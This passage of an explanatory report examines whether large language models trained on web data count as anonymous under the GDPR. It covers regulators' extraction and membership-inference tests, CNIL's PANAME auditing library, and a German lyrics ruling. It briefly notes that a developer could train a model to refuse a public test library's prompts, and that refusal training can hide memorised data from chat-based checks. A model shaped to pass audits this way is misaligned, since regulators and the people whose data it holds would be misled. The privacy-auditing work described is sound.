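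Such a change would affect the evidence companies need. The EDPB's test covers the means available to the developer or anyone else, so one strong attack by a stranger can defeat a claim of anonymity. If each organisation had to consider only its own means, the bakery could rely on testing the chatbot through its ordinary interface, which misses most of what the weights hold. Marta would then have to find out which of many companies has enough access for the law to apply to it.

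### What authorities do in practice

Most supervision happens before any formal dispute about anonymity. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) oversees many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the DPC before launch, separately from its formal inquiries. The aim is to change the design before the product processes people's data.

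An advantage of this arrangement is that a developer may show a regulator test results it would never publish. But the DPC groups its observations on AI under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no separate heading for memorisation. Outsiders have little information about how strong an extraction test the DPC would accept.

The British programme began in 2025 with eleven developers, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. The other ten (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI) have introduced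 or promised changes, including clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

The ten companies' commitments to assess safeguards more strictly don't yet show how much personal data their models have memorised. The ICO accepts that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law, and DIGIT reports that the ICO is raising the problem with the government. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists the kinds of data the ICO worries could be extracted, including email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that give software access to an online service. An attacker who extracts a password or API key could break into other systems.

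The ICO can also demand evidence that outsiders can't get. The Data (Use and Access) Act gives it new powers to require technical reports on models and to summon witnesses (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). It could use these powers to ask for a test of the model as it was before chat training, with the output filter switched off. It could also ask for every result rather than just the best one, which would deal with the selective reporting described in the previous section.

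Sensitive data, such as health information, poses a harder problem because the GDPR prohibits processing it except under narrow conditions, none of which fits the training of large models well. In draft guidelines on web scraping from 2026, which Jameson summarises, the EDPB acknowledges that even a developer who uses filters can't always tell beforehand whether a scrape will pick up such data. It suggests that sensitive data that remains by accident may escape the ban in some cases if the developer, among other conditions, takes measures to prevent it from spreading. Extraction tests are one way to check whether those measures work, provided the tester looks for more than phone numbers and email addresses.

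### A shared tool for testing

The French authority, CNIL, has gone furthest in turning the EDPB's opinion into tests that companies can run. It consulted AI developers and users on how the GDPR applies to models, and according to CNIL's *Synthese des contributions* (2025), their answers informed a practical guide. CNIL interprets the opinion to mean that the GDPR applies to many models trained on personal data because of what they memorise. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), a developer who wants to establish that the GDPR does not apply to such a model very often has to show that it resists privacy attacks.

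PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is a software library for running such attacks. CNIL started the project in June 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN, and a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The partners planned to finish by December 2026 and intended to release all or part of the library as open source, so that companies could run some of the standard extraction tests efficiently and cheaply. About thirty companies took part in trials. The partners warn that a negative result doesn't rule out leakage.

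In March 2026, more than a year after the EDPB told authorities to look at attack tests, CNIL (2026) wrote that no unified framework existed for coding them. Two developers could both report that they had tested for membership inference but have run quite different tests. One might have used a simple loss threshold, and the other LiRA with more than a hundred comparison models.

Shared code makes such results comparable and makes it harder for a developer to choose a weak version of an attack without anyone noticing. It also lets an authority repeat the developer's test, if it can get access to the model. But shared code doesn't establish how low a score has to be. And because the attacks are public, a developer could train its model to refuse the library's prompts, so the authority should run at least some attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

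### Lists of sources and song lyrics

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, they have to identify the main datasets, the kinds of data, and the most important websites they collected text from. Larger providers have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took.

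The orchestra's small site would probably fall in the other 90%. Even if the summary did name it, Marta would learn only that the provider had collected something from the site, not whether her page survived the filters or whether the model had memorised it. Such a list is more useful to a forum or newspaper with a large site, which learns where to start asking questions. But even a complete and accurate list of sources doesn't show whether the model memorised personal data from them.

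A German court has accepted a model's outputs as evidence of memorisation. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store or copy particular training data. In November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and concluded that the models had memorised them. It considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and held that memorising them in the weights was itself copying under copyright law. The judgment wasn't final when the court delivered it.

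The court inferred from the model's outputs that its weights contained the lyrics, without requiring anyone to find them in the weights file. Extraction attacks rely on the same inference. The ruling is in tension with the idea that a model holds only abstract statistics, but it doesn't bind a supervisory authority, and copyright law and data protection law address different questions.

Marta's case would be harder to prove this way, because a model might guess a phone number but not a whole verse of a song. If ChatGPT had refused to reproduce the lyrics, that would have been poor evidence that the model hadn't memorised them.

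### Can a test show that the likelihood is insignificant?

The EDPB's opinion doesn't specify whether a likelihood of one in a thousand is insignificant, how many attempts a developer should allow an attacker, or how large a sample to test. This leaves authorities free to judge unusual cases, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date. But developers have to guess what evidence will be enough, and two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

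Whether a model meets the EDPB's standard depends heavily on the words "for any data subject". Suppose two models were trained on data containing the phone numbers of 10 million people. A determined attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting each person's number from model A. From model B, the attacker can always extract the numbers of the same 500 people and never anyone else's. Model A arguably meets the standard, since the likelihood is tiny for everybody, but model B clearly fails it for those 500 people.

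An attack on 1,000 randomly chosen people will almost certainly give a clean result for model A and, as calculated earlier, about 95% of the time for model B, so the test can hardly distinguish the model that passes from the one that fails. A random sample supports a statement about the average person, but the law protects each person separately. To find the 500, the developer has to attack every record or know which people are most at risk.

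Authorities also have to decide whether to assess the risk to each person or the risk that anyone's data will leak. Someone who attacked all 10 million records in model A would expect to extract about ten real numbers, so the model passes on individual risk but will almost certainly leak somebody's data. The EDPB's wording fits the individual test better, but an authority concerned about attackers who don't care whose data they get may prefer the other.

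The legal test also isn't quite a test for memorisation. Researchers exclude correct guesses, but the EDPB asks whether someone can obtain personal data about people in the training set. It also mentions data that is inaccurate because a model inferred it statistically. In one passage, it asks authorities to check that no output relates to those people. An authority that follows this broader wording might count Marta's number even if the model inferred it from the fax number in the prompt.

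Counting every such guess would make the standard impossible to meet, since any capable model can guess a birth year from a graduation date. It is more workable to count only data that the model makes easier to obtain because it was trained on that person's record. A developer could test this with reference models or planted canaries. Fernando's calls would be strong evidence that Gemini isn't anonymous if it had memorised his number. If the model made the number up, the calls caused him the same trouble but are much weaker evidence about the training data in its weights.

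Some attacks on the EDPB's list are also very easy to withstand. Even LiRA did little better than chance on models trained once through their data, so nearly any developer of a large model could report that the model resists membership inference. An authority should give that report little weight unless the developer also shows that the same attack detects records the model is known to have memorised. Testing through the chat interface addresses only the second half of the EDPB's test. The first half concerns the model itself, so the developer has to test the weights.

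Differential privacy fits the legal standard better than any attack, because its limit also covers attacks that nobody has tried. The EDPB calls such techniques crucial in describing how authorities should assess training methods. But whether the limit makes the likelihood insignificant depends on the secret. As shown earlier, an ε of 2 protects a random phone number in a single record very well, but hardly protects a yes-or-no fact such as an illness. A developer could therefore have a convincing case for the same model about phone numbers and a weak one about diagnoses.

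The evidence suggests that a large model trained on the open web is not anonymous. Researchers have extracted personal data from several such models, the cost can be low, and a test that extracts none covers too few people and attacks to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for everyone. An authority should presume that the GDPR applies unless the developer has unusually strong evidence that it doesn't. A small model might well meet the EDPB's standard if a hospital trains it on its own records, strictly limits each patient's influence on it and keeps it on its own computers. The hospital knows whose records it used, can test attacks on all of them and can control who has access to the model.

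The ICO asks developers for something easier to show with tests. According to Poireault, they have to demonstrate safeguards that "materially reduce risk", which they can do by running the same attack with and without the safeguard. If removing duplicates cuts the number of extractable phone numbers from 10,000 to 500, the safeguard works, and the developer doesn't have to prove that none remain. The developer should run the attack on the model itself, because refusal training alone would lower the count in a chat window.
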